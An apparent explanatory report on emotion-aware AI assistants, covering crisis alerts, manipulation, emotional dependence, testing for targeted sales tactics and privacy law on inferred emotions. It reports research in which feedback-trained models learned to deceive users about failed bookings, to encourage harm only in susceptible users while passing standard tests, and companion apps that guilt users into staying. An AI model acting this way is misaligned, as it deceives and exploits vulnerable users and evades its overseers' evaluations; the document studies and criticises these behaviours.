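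Alerting the wrong person can endanger the user. A user may be suicidal because of violence at home, or because of a secret that the alert would expose. An unexpected police visit can frighten someone in crisis and, at worst, end in force or detention. The company may not know where the user is. According to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025), as of August 2025 OpenAI flagged messages in which users threatened others but did not refer self-harm conversations to the police.

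Threats to others are different because the possible victim has not agreed to bear the risk. Edelson PC (2026) states that OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police about a user who later carried out a shooting, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly. In a separate case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the attacker planned.

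In 2017, Joseph Franklin and colleagues combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, advised in 2011 against using risk scales to predict suicide, and repeated that advice in 2022. Clinicians struggle to predict suicide even though they can meet their patients and ask follow-up questions, so a company has little reason to expect that it can do so with a score based on typed messages.

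However, most of those studies tried to predict events months or years ahead, which is a different task from responding to a user who describes a plan to attempt suicide tonight. The evidence is therefore a strong argument against giving every user a long-term suicide risk score, but a much weaker one against acting on an explicit statement of intent.

Trusted Contact avoids some of these problems because the user chooses the person in advance and can remove them at any time. But it can't help someone who never signed up or has nobody to nominate, and isolated people are likely to be overrepresented in both groups. People in either group would still depend on the assistant's reply and a helpline.

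For the example assistant, a reasonable starting point is to show crisis resources at a low threshold and have the model ask directly about suicide whenever the conversation leaves real doubt. The team should offer alerts to a chosen contact only if it can pay for trained reviewers around the clock, because an alert that arrives on Monday about a message from Friday night may be useless. The company should contact emergency services without the user's agreement only if a person judges that the danger is specific and imminent, and the user's location is reliably known. Before users confide in the assistant, the team should tell them who may read a flagged conversation and whom the company might contact.

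## Preventing manipulation through emotional knowledge

An assistant that can tell when a user is lonely, frightened or exhausted can use that knowledge to help or manipulate them, sometimes with the same words. "I'm here whenever you need me" might comfort a bereaved user or stop a subscriber from cancelling. To distinguish help from manipulation, developers need a definition of manipulation, but philosophers haven't agreed on one.

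### What counts as manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several competing accounts of manipulation. According to one, manipulation bypasses reason by changing what people do without giving them anything to weigh up, as subliminal advertising is supposed to. Taken literally, this leaves out most everyday manipulation, because the target of a guilt trip, for example, still thinks about what to do. But if bypassing reason means any influence other than rational argument, the account includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview.

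Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. This account fits a system that uses a mood reading the user doesn't know about to choose when to act. It doesn't fit nagging or guilt trips very well, since the target can usually see what is happening.

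The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulating people means deceiving them or playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers both guilt trips and lies, but it doesn't explain what they have in common.

The table applies the three accounts to things a chatbot might do.

| | Does it bypass reason? | Is it hidden? | Does it exploit a weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting a grieving user | Only if every appeal to emotion counts | No, unless the company secretly tunes the comfort to prolong sessions | No, unless it suggests that nobody else cares |
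| Making replies duller at 2 a.m. so that the user goes to bed | Yes | Yes | Arguably, since it relies on the user's tiredness |
| Telling a lonely user "I'll miss you if you don't upgrade" | Partly, since the user still decides, but out of guilt | The offer is open, but the reason for its timing may not be | Yes |

An honest way to encourage sleep is to point out that it is 2 a.m. and that the user has an exam at nine. This gives a reason and hides nothing, so it isn't manipulative on any of the three accounts. Duller replies might work better, and the user might even be grateful, but most philosophers think an influence can be wrongfully manipulative even when it benefits its target. On a common view, there is always a presumption against manipulation, but something important enough can outweigh it. Saving a life might be important enough, but an earlier bedtime probably isn't, especially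 when one honest sentence might have worked.

Selling a paid plan to a lonely user is manipulative when the sale depends on the loneliness rather than on what the plan offers. Selling to lonely people isn't manipulative in itself, since they may get good value from the plan.

Some accounts also require an intention to manipulate, which a chatbot may not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries variations of an interface and keeps those that increase engagement. It could end up with tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulators need not intend to mislead anyone; it is enough that they don't care whether their influence gives people good reasons. This standard is sensible for companies, which could otherwise avoid blame by never checking what their systems have learned.

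Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation undermines autonomy, but *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology does so.

### Timing, tailoring and pretended need

Knowing a user's emotions could help a manipulator choose when to make an argument. In *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, Lachman (2026) imagines a nurse who has told an employer's chatbot about burnout, poor sleep and the cost of a divorce. The hospital is short of staff and offers extra shifts at reduced pay. When the nurse asks whether to accept, the chatbot has the information it needs to argue either way. If it argued for accepting because of unpaid bills, the argument would probably work best on the day a bill arrives.

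*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that knows someone's emotional vulnerabilities could choose the appeal that person is least able to resist. Over time, it could also shift what the person wants towards whatever is profitable, so that it seems to be serving their wishes. These warnings are based on argument rather than experiments.

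A chatbot can also pretend to be hurt or to need the user. Véliz calls this doubly deceptive, because a chatbot that sends a laughing emoji isn't laughing and, in Véliz's view, can't feel amusement. Even a crude social cue can change behaviour. In an experiment Véliz cites, people put more money in an honesty box for tea and coffee when a photograph of eyes was nearby. Véliz proposes making chatbots noticeably different from humans and restricting their emotive language. A complete ban on such language would also rule out some harmless warmth, so it may be better to let the assistant acknowledge the user's feelings but never claim that the user's choices hurt it.

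### Learning to manipulate from approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn these tactics from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without anyone designing them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. They trained it on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

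Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-style chats, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that supported this, so the model learned to encourage it. In another setting, the model's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

In the most worrying experiment, only 2% of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Training favours this targeting because it earns the most approval. In a simplified example with 100 users, 98 approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 approvals and giving everyone encouragement earns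 two, but a model that can tell the users apart earns all 100.

Harmful behaviour persisted even when up to 75% of the training data came from standard safety datasets. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also didn't detect the targeting. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's.

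The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues also admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The model received a written description of each user's character, although the result held when the descriptions didn't say that the susceptible users were gullible. The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial products.

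Later evidence comes from real users. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in April 2025 suggested that approval ratings can push a deployed model towards flattery. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it make personal decisions such as what to text a partner. Users gave all three kinds a thumbs-up more often than average.

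Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, but well below average when users regretted acting on the AI's advice or sending messages it had drafted. Approval therefore seems to drop when people notice the harm, which they often don't. The data can't show whether the same users would have preferred a better reply, and people who rate conversations may not be typical.

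Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training and is meant to reward helpful, honest and harmless ones. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit these behaviours. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest didn't make the behaviours much more or less common. So this preference model didn't show the bias found in the raw ratings, but it didn't correct the problem either.

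### When users try to say goodbye

Companion apps often make money from subscriptions or advertising, so they benefit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users try to leave. Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. An app can use a goodbye to detect that a user is about to leave, without inferring an emotion.

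The researchers then tested six popular apps, collecting 200 replies to farewells from each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The paper's abstract refers to "real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the farewells and only the replies came from the apps.

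In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

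| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
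| Neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

All five replies kept people in the chat longer. The paper's headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, which is so large because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost nothing. The hook kept people for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye. In a third experiment, the hook worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

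De Freitas and colleagues inferred why people stayed from ratings of how they had felt and from the chats themselves, rather than by asking them directly. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hook. Anger was linked to sending more messages after each of the five replies, but not to staying longer, probably because people paused to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effects. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about 75% repeated that they were leaving, 31% seemed curious, 15% reacted negatively and 43% replied politely, some even to a chatbot that had pretended to grab their arm.

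Part of the effect may be unrelated to emotion, because anyone who hears "one more thing" will ask what it is, whereas a neutral goodbye needs no answer. A fairer comparison would include a harmless question, such as whether the user wants a summary of the chat. The study also doesn't show why the apps behave this way. Developers may have written the tactics into the instructions, or the models may have learned them from fiction or from training to increase engagement.

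The last column of the table suggests that a company relying on customer complaints could miss some manipulative tactics. People disliked restraint and neglect enough to consider leaving the app. They recognised the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more likely to say they would leave. The hook kept people longest and carried no detectable commercial penalty, so market pressure is unlikely to remove it.

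*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists steering people into prolonged, repeated or unintended use among the manipulative design patterns found in language models. The example assistant's team can prevent the simplest version by having the assistant answer a goodbye with a goodbye. If the user may be in danger, the assistant should ask about their safety before they go.

### Does heavy use cause emotional dependence?

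Emotional dependence is a more serious concern than extra minutes in one chat, which do little harm. Users are emotionally dependent when they rely on a chatbot for emotional needs so much that it harms their lives or relationships.

The best-known trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

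At first, the voice versions seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce dependence. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable with other people.

That last result is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants largely chose how much to use it. Heavy use could make people lonely, lonely people could use chatbots more, or something else, such as losing a job, could cause both. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. A better test would randomly limit some users to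 ten minutes a day.

In a companion analysis, Phang and colleagues (2025) examined more than three million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Emotional use was rare overall and concentrated in a small group, so an average across all users could hide serious problems in that group. The analysis has the same difficulty establishing cause and effect.

Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence that isolation often comes before reliance on a chatbot. They grouped 3,850 conversations with signs of reliance on Claude into 70 clusters. In about a quarter of the clusters, users' other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. In most of the others, users had some support, and the chatbot filled gaps in it. But the researchers only had single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had helped drive users' friends away.

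Experiments on the benefits of conversational AI have had mixed results. In earlier work by De Freitas and colleagues, people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, and the conversations relieved their loneliness, largely because they felt heard. Two later randomised trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues (both 2025), found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being. These results are compatible, since a conversation can help for an evening without having a lasting effect. The lack of a lasting benefit isn't evidence of harm.

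A team therefore has no good basis for treating a certain number of hours as proof of dependence. It could instead look for signs that the chatbot is replacing other things in a user's life, such as the user cancelling plans to keep talking or panicking about message limits. It should also avoid rewarding the model for longer sessions, because that would count dependence as success.

### Does knowing the emotion make persuasion stronger?

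AI can clearly persuade people, but it is less certain whether knowing someone's emotional state makes it more persuasive. Lachman cites studies in which personalised content was 65% more persuasive, but the research is less consistent than that figure suggests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Matz and colleagues (2024), who found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, with Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who found that personalisation had only small effects and that the amount of factual information in the replies mattered more. Neither result settles whether emotional knowledge aids persuasion, because a personality profile describes what someone is usually like, not how they feel now.

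Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of pushing them towards one option. In one condition, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

The researchers counted these tactics only in conversations about public policy, where they appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them and 8.8% when it only had the goal. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds. Participants were also less likely to end up agreeing with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. That doesn't prove that such appeals backfire, since the model may have tried them mainly on people who were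 already resisting. The model also had no reading of each participant's emotions, and the researchers leave highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people for future work.

There is no good direct evidence that emotion readings make AI more persuasive. An experiment could test this by comparing three versions of an AI persuader. The first would receive each participant's self-reported emotion, the second the emotion of another participant chosen at random, and the third no emotion information. If the first were more persuasive than the second, accurate knowledge would explain the difference. If the first two were equally persuasive and both were more persuasive than the third, emotional language alone would be enough to increase persuasion.

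A company could still profit from weak or inaccurate readings. If a correct guess earns a seller $20 and a wrong one costs the seller 20 cents by annoying the customer, then by the earlier rule, *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*), acting on the guess is profitable if it is right more than about 1% of the time. The inaccuracy of emotion inference therefore gives users little protection against sales tactics.

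### The comparison test

A team can check how its assistant uses emotional information by hiding that information and seeing what changes.

1. Take a message that reveals an emotion and write a second version with the same facts and request but without the emotional cues. If the system also uses a label or a stored profile, remove that too.
2. Generate perhaps 50 replies to each version, because replies vary at random.
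3. List the consistent differences, including offers, prices, urgency, omitted facts and claims about the chatbot's own feelings.
4. For each difference, ask whose interest it serves, and whether the user would accept it if the assistant explained the reason.

Williams and colleagues similarly showed their trained model two users who differed only in character. Its advice differed between the two, revealing targeting that standard tests had missed.

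Suppose the example assistant has a free plan with a daily message limit and a paid plan for $20 a month. The user facing eviction, whose savings have run out, reaches the limit at 11 p.m. and writes that they can't face the night alone. In the neutral version, the user only asks how to continue the conversation, and the assistant explains that the limit resets at 8 a.m. and gives the price of the paid plan. The assistant might reply in several ways when the emotional cues are restored.

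| Reply to the distressed user | What has changed | Whose interest the change serves |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate leaving you alone tonight. Upgrade and I can stay." | Pretended attachment and added urgency | The company's |
| "The paid plan is $20 a month." | It no longer mentions that the free limit resets in the morning | The company's |
| "You don't need to pay. We can carry on for now. Are you safe tonight?" | No sales offer, and a question about safety | The user's |
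| "The limit resets at 8 a.m. With money this tight, I'd stay on the free plan." | Advice against buying | The user's, at the company's expense |

The second reply is polite and accurate, and a reviewer who saw it alone would probably approve it. The team therefore has to compare replies instead of only looking for emotional language. It should also count how often each kind of reply appears. If the paid plan comes up in 10% of replies to neutral messages and 30% of replies to distressed ones, the system is promoting the plan more to people in distress, even if each offer looks harmless.

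### Where the test fails

Even when the label is hidden, the model can still infer the user's emotion from the message, so the test uses a version of the message rewritten to remove the emotion. This doesn't work when the facts themselves imply distress. If a user mentions an eviction notice, for example, removing the distress would mean removing the notice, which would also change the practical help the user needs. For such messages, the team may have to compare replies with and without the label, which tests only part of the system.

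The test also misses manipulation that doesn't depend on the user's emotion. If an assistant answers every goodbye with "one more thing" to keep the user talking, comparing its replies to happy and miserable users would show no difference. Reviewers therefore also need to check whether each reply is acceptable on its own.

Random samples can also miss misbehavior that affects few users. If a model misbehaves with 2% of users, a random sample of 50 messages has a 36% chance of containing none from those users. The team should therefore deliberately include people who are isolated, gullible or already attached to the assistant. Single replies still won't reveal a gradual change in what someone wants or whom they talk to, so the team also has to follow consenting users for months.

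Finally, people can disagree about whose interest a difference in treatment serves. A discount for someone short of money helps the user and also wins a customer. A reminder to sleep may be welcome to one person and patronising to another. Asking users afterwards helps, although the ratings of Claude conversations show that people sometimes approve of replies that harm them.

For sales, simple restrictions avoid many of these disputes. The team can keep emotion readings out of the code that sets prices, offers, renewal messages and notifications, and can tell the model never to bring up the paid plan when a user is in distress. If the user asks about it, the assistant should give the same price and terms as it gives everyone else.

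## Handling inferred emotions as personal data

If a system labels the eviction message "despair", the company has information that the user never gave it. The user may not know that the label exists, and may think it is wrong.

Privacy rules are poorly suited to inferred emotions because they start from the data a company collects. *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready* (Chesterman, 2026) lists the usual questions in data protection law: which data a company collects, whether the person consented, whether the data are accurate, how long the company keeps them and who else receives them. Most of these questions are harder to answer when the data are inferred. For example, people who agree to send a message can't meaningfully consent to an inference they didn't foresee, and people are poor at foreseeing what can be inferred. In *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), 240 Americans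 judged what a language model could infer from short texts and did only slightly better than chance.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, distinguish memories, which are facts taken from what a user said, from inferences, which go beyond those facts. For example, "received an eviction notice" is a memory, while "feels hopeless" is an inference, though it would be a memory if the user had typed "I feel hopeless".

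### Three ways to judge an inference

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting it came from. Monteiro and colleagues list the relevant factors as the type of information, the social context, the recipient and the conditions on passing it on. For example, a tenant's doctor may tell a nurse that the tenant is in despair, but should not tell the landlord. By the same reasoning, an assistant may take a user's despair into account when choosing its words, because the user wrote to it for help, but a lender should not have that information.

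The theory is harder to apply to chatbots than to doctors because people haven't settled the norms for chatbots. A company could also change users' expectations just by making a practice routine. Nissenbaum addresses this by asking whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting, which for an assistant means helping the user. The theory is also hard to apply to inferences because it describes information passing between people. A company makes an inference internally, so the user never had a chance to set conditions on it.

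*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2018) proposes a new legal right covering "high-risk" inferences, those that feed into important decisions and either damage privacy or reputation or are hard to verify. A company would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person could then challenge the result.

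A lender that refused a loan because of the label "despair" would struggle to justify the inference under this right, since language models match writers' own emotion labels poorly. However, the right would probably not apply to an assistant that only softens its tone, because that is hardly an important decision. "Reasonable" is also flexible enough that a company with good lawyers could justify almost any inference.

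Chesterman's broader proposal, "inference protection", would require companies to identify when their systems infer emotional state, mental health, sexuality or political views, and to meet higher standards of necessity, transparency, retention and user control. The strictest duties would apply to systems that invite emotional reliance, however they are marketed. Users should also know whether a system is designed to support them or to keep them using it and show them advertisements.

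The main practical objection is to the duty to identify inferences. If the duty covered implicit representations, companies would have to extract and label them, creating the sensitive records the rule is meant to limit. A workable version would apply once a system labels an inference, stores it or uses it for something other than the reply. Companies could also claim that nearly any inference is "necessary" for a more empathetic product, so regulators would have to ask what users would lose without it.

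### What users expect and accept

Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that draws inferences about people from their exported ChatGPT histories and shows which messages each inference came from. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves. They were mostly curious rather than upset, and their average comfort rating was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

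People were less comfortable with intrusive inferences that also surprised them, rating their comfort at 1.7 on average, compared with 3.2 for intrusive inferences they expected. When the tool suggested that one participant might be socially isolated, she objected that she hadn't realised her chats could reveal it. Another participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't think it needed to remember "any sort of emotional things".

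Comfort varied most with who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 for the chatbot company improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. This supports contextual integrity, since the inferences were the same in all three cases.

The study was small, and its participants were familiar with AI and willing to run their chat histories through a research tool, so the general public may be less relaxed. Participants could also see the evidence for each inference, which companies seldom show. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (Chiu and Foote, 2026) describes how companion apps blur the boundary between intimacy and dealing with an institution. For example, a user may want the companion, but not the company behind it, to know about a bad night.

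### The life of one label

Suppose the user sends the eviction message on 3 March and the example assistant's classifier returns "despair, 0.82".

The safest choice is to create no emotion label and let the model respond to the message directly. But then the team can't measure how often the assistant misreads people, or use the label to bring in a human.

**Logging.** If the team needs labels, it can store them separately from account numbers and delete them quickly. At 20 million messages a week, with one label per message, a company that keeps labels for a year holds about a billion, while one that deletes them after 30 days holds about 86 million. However, the team may be unable to investigate a complaint that arrives after the relevant labels have been deleted.

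A stored memory such as "feels hopeless about housing" may be out of date within months, so it is safer to store feelings only when the user asks and to give each entry an expiry date. However, some users will then have to explain a painful situation again, and someone with recurring depression might have wanted the assistant to notice the pattern.

**Training.** The team might use the message and its label to train the next classifier. Removing the user's name isn't enough to anonymise the message if the text mentions an employer, a street and a court date. It is also hard to remove one person's influence from a trained model, so the team should train only on messages from users who have agreed to it. The team will then have less data, and probably too little from people in the worst distress.

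**Sharing.** When the assistant passes a conversation to a human agent, it can send "wants to talk to a person" instead of "despair", but this gives the agent less warning of the user's state. Courts and police may also demand records. *'AI privilege' debate looms large as chatbots are entrusted with users' secrets* (Newman, 2026) describes a growing argument over whether chats deserve special protection from disclosure. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) proposes a "Sealed Mode" for the most sensitive conversations, which would replace the company's promises with technical constraints on it. Depending on its design, this mode could also prevent staff from reviewing a crisis flag.

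**Deletion.** Deleting a message doesn't necessarily delete the label, memory entry, backup or advertising topic derived from it. The team therefore needs a record of which data was derived from which, so that one request removes everything. Even with such a record, a court can prevent deletion. In the copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a US court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. Deletion can also destroy evidence that users need. The parents in *Raine* rely on moderation scores that OpenAI had kept, and a company that deleted such scores every week would be harder to hold to account.

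### When an inferred emotion becomes health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on exam answers. An emotion label attached to an account is therefore personal data even if it is wrong.

The law gives health data stronger protection and defines them to include information that reveals someone's mental health. No EU judgment seems to have decided when an emotion inferred from text counts as health data, but the EU Court of Justice has read the protected categories broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing a partner's name could indirectly reveal sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms* (2023) it held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In *Lindenapotheke*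 (2024) it treated orders for non-prescription medicines from a pharmacy as health data, although the customer might have been buying them for someone else.

Applied to an assistant's labels, these rulings suggest something like the following.

| Stored label | Health data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Annoyed by the last answer" | Probably not | A passing reaction reveals nothing about health |
| "Despair", on one message | Unclear | Despair is a normal reaction to eviction, but may also suggest illness |
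| "Low mood on 19 of the last 30 days" | Probably | Duration is part of what clinicians use to diagnose depression |
| "Possible depression", or a suicide-risk flag | Almost certainly | It is a statement about mental health, even if mistaken |

It is safer for a product team to treat doubtful cases as health data. Doing so loses some convenience, but a team that wrongly treats them as ordinary data may have processed the data of every European user unlawfully. One could reasonably object that if a single "sad" counts as health data, so does much of what people type, and the legal category becomes meaningless. That is a concern about the law, though, and a poor basis for designing a product.

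### Legal basis, access and correction

Each use of personal data needs one of six legal bases, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest. Reading a message to answer it is probably necessary for the contract with the user. Using the inferred emotion for product statistics is a separate purpose, and the company would have to show that its interest outweighs the user's. Advertising is harder to justify. In *Meta Platforms*, the court doubted that a social network could rely on a contract for personalised advertising, and held that, without users' consent, the network's commercial interest did not outweigh their rights.

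To process health data, the company also needs one of a short list of exceptions, usually explicit consent for a general assistant. The exception for saving a life applies only if the person cannot consent, which is rarely true of someone who is typing. A team that flags users in danger therefore needs legal advice before launch.

Users can ask for a copy of their data, and a company normally has a month to reply, or three in complex cases. In practice it can take longer. *Smoke Screens and Scapegoats*, by Piispanen, Myllyviita and colleagues, reports that one of the researchers asked Replika for his data on 28 March 2024 and had still not received it by 10 August. An assistant could avoid much of this delay by showing each stored inference in the settings, with its date and the message it came from.

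A recorded feeling is harder to correct than an address because nobody can look up the right answer. Whether the record is wrong also depends on its wording. If the user was furious, "this user is in despair" is false, but "the classifier labelled this message 'despair'" is still true, so a company could use the second wording to refuse every correction.

In *Nowak*, the court said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, which suggests when an inferred emotion should be corrected. An exam candidate can't correct wrong answers afterwards, since the script exists to show what the candidate knew at the time. Similarly, a log kept to study the classifier's mistakes has to keep those mistakes, though the team should add the user's account beside each one. A memory entry has a different purpose, which is to shape future replies, so the user's account should replace the inference without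 proof. The system must then avoid making the same inference again from the same chats.

One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted to be able to correct an inference just by replying that it was wrong. Others accepted that an inference was accurate but wanted to limit who could use it. An assistant should offer both controls, because a way to correct errors wouldn't help the second group.

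### The Replika decision

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It suspended the order in June on conditions that included a proper privacy notice and age checks. Its final decision, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), concerns the app as it was on the day of the first order. The Garante fined Luka €5 million on three grounds:

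1. Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of data. Its privacy policy mentioned contract and consent in general terms, without connecting them to particular uses, and gave no basis for using data to develop its language model.
2. The policy was inadequate. It was available only in English, gave no specific storage periods and didn't make clear that the service was for adults.
3. Luka had no way of checking ages. The app asked for a name, an email address and a gender, and didn't block users who said that they were children.

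According to the decision, Luka said that it kept data for "as long as it deems reasonably necessary" for a good experience. It said that it developed its model using snippets of conversation, users' reactions and their ratings of a chat as happy, neutral or sad, after removing names and shuffling the snippets. It also said that it did not use conversations for advertising.

Luka argued that it didn't collect sensitive data, and that users who shared such data spontaneously had given explicit consent. This seems weak, because telling a companion chatbot about a panic attack is not an express statement that a company may process health data, and it doesn't cover conclusions that the user never typed. The decision doesn't settle the point. The Garante's first order cited the article on sensitive data, but none of the three infringements it finally punished involved that article.

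The case is therefore a better precedent on paperwork and age checks than on inferred emotions. Luka offered no defence to the final charges but later appealed against the decision. Garante privacy's *AI* (2025), the press release announcing the fine, reports that Luka's newer age checks were still deficient and that the authority had opened a separate inquiry into how the company trains its model.

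### Advertising based on chats

In 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document, prepared for an advertiser, that described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data and had never been used to target advertisements. It admitted that the research had skipped its usual review. Chatbots have made the handling of such data a more pressing issue, since people now type these feelings directly into a company's product.

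Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's typed and spoken conversations with its AI features to choose content and advertisements on its platforms. Its example is someone who chats about hiking and then sees advertisements for boots. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) notes that the revised privacy policy covers prompts, replies and feedback, and no longer details the information Facebook uses to choose advertisements. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 this use of chats did not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, and that users elsewhere had no switch to turn it off.

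OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, and they now appear in 89 countries by Zoltan's count. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the ads run below answers on the Free and Go plans, that they don't influence the answers and that advertisers never see the chats.

| | Meta AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Where the advertisements appear | Facebook, Instagram and other Meta products | Below the chatbot's answers |
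| What the company uses | Conversations with its AI features | The current chat and, with personalisation on, past chats and memory |
| Topics it says it excludes | Religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, race or ethnicity, philosophical beliefs, union membership | "Sensitive topics", including personal health, mental health and politics |

Neither list mentions emotion itself. Meta's list covers loneliness, grief or fear of eviction only if Meta treats the emotion as a matter of health. OpenAI's list is better because it names mental health, but OpenAI's system might classify the eviction message as a question about housing or money. A lender that met OpenAI's rules for advertisers could then advertise a high-interest loan to someone with no savings.

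Advertising exclusions can also change. In its launch announcement, OpenAI ruled out advertisements near "sensitive or regulated topics" such as health. Its help page now refers to *personal* health, and allows some health and financial companies to advertise if they meet strict criteria. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that the rules had changed four times since March.

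To keep advertisements out of emotional conversations, a company has to detect those conversations, which means running a classifier on every chat eligible for advertising. Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of Claude conversations are emotional. At that rate, a detector with 90% recall would leave 2,900 emotional conversations in every million open to advertising. The classifier's results are also sensitive, because a record that a user's chats were closed to advertising on 12 nights in March reveals a lot about how that user was feeling that month. The company should use each result once, to withhold the advertisement, and then discard it.

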